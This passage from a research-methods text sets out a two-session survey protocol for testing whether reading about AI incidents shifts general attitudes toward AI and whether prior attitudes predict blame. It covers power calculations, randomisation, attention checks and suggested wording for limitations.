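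Blackwell and colleagues' analysis of the Kenyan data shows how fragile conclusions about subgroups can be. They calculated which results were possible if the timing of the land question had changed some people's answers to it. Once they allowed that more than 7% of respondents' answers could have been changed, they could no longer tell from the people who answered after the speech whether the speech worked better on those who felt insecure about their land.

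An accurate description would be: "Participants rated AI in general after reading five accounts of harm. Their scores describe attitudes after this exposure and should not be interpreted as prior attitudes or as an estimate of public opinion." It is not enough to mention the order in the methods section while calling the scores "prior attitudes" elsewhere.

### A protocol for a study of AI incidents

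A researcher can use a two-session study with a control group to test whether reading about AI incidents changes general attitudes and whether prior attitudes predict blame.

The sample must be large enough to detect a change of 0.2 standard deviations on either GAAIS subscale with 80% power. To be cautious, the researcher assumes that the pretest shrinks the effect to 0.16 and correlates at 0.7 with the later score. Because the study tests two subscales, it uses a stricter significance threshold of 2.5% for each, which replaces 1.96 in the formula with 2.24. The study then needs about 380 people per group, or 760 in total. Recruiting about 850 adults, with quotas for age, sex and education, allows for 10% failing to return.

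In the first session, participants read a short definition of AI and complete all 20 GAAIS items in mixed order. The items appear among questions about other technologies, which makes the focus on AI less obvious. They also report how often they use AI. Separate questions about job losses and personal data cover two common worries that the GAAIS leaves out.

In the second session, a week later, the researcher gives participants an attention check and then randomly assigns them to harmful or uneventful cases. The check comes first because a check after the cases could remove different kinds of people from each group. Lundgren and Tallberg put their check before their regulatory proposals, and reported results both with and without the people who failed it.

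The researcher prepares accounts of 20 real incidents and, for each, an account of the same system doing the same job without failing. This keeps the system's autonomy constant, which matters because autonomy alone can make AI seem more threatening. Each person reads five accounts, drawn at random from their group's 20, so the result depends less on a few striking stories. After each account, they rate how responsible the AI, its developer and its operator were for the outcome. They then complete the GAAIS again and say which AI they had in mind. At the end, they guess the purpose of the study and learn which accounts the researcher invented.

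A month later, everyone receives the GAAIS again. The researcher reports dropout by group and treats the follow-up results as secondary because the remaining sample will be smaller.

**Analysis.** For each subscale, the main model is

later score = a + b × harmful cases + c × first-session score + error,

where "harmful cases" is 1 for people who read about failures and 0 for the others. The estimate of b is the effect of the failures. The researcher reports it for both subscales, along with the invariance tests, the results without the errors item and the answers about which AI people had in mind. Nobody is excluded for guessing the purpose.

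To test whether prior attitude predicts blame, the researcher uses only the first-session scores of people who read harmful cases. With 380 people, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.14 at the usual 5% threshold. A correlation would not prove that attitude causes blame, because something else, such as distrust of large companies, could affect both.

**Wording of the limitation.** "We measured prior attitudes one week before participants read the cases. Answering the scale may have influenced their later responses and made the effect of the cases look smaller. Participants rated responsibility before they completed the scale again, so our estimate reflects both reading about the incidents and judging them. It applies to the kinds of incident we selected, not to AI news in general."
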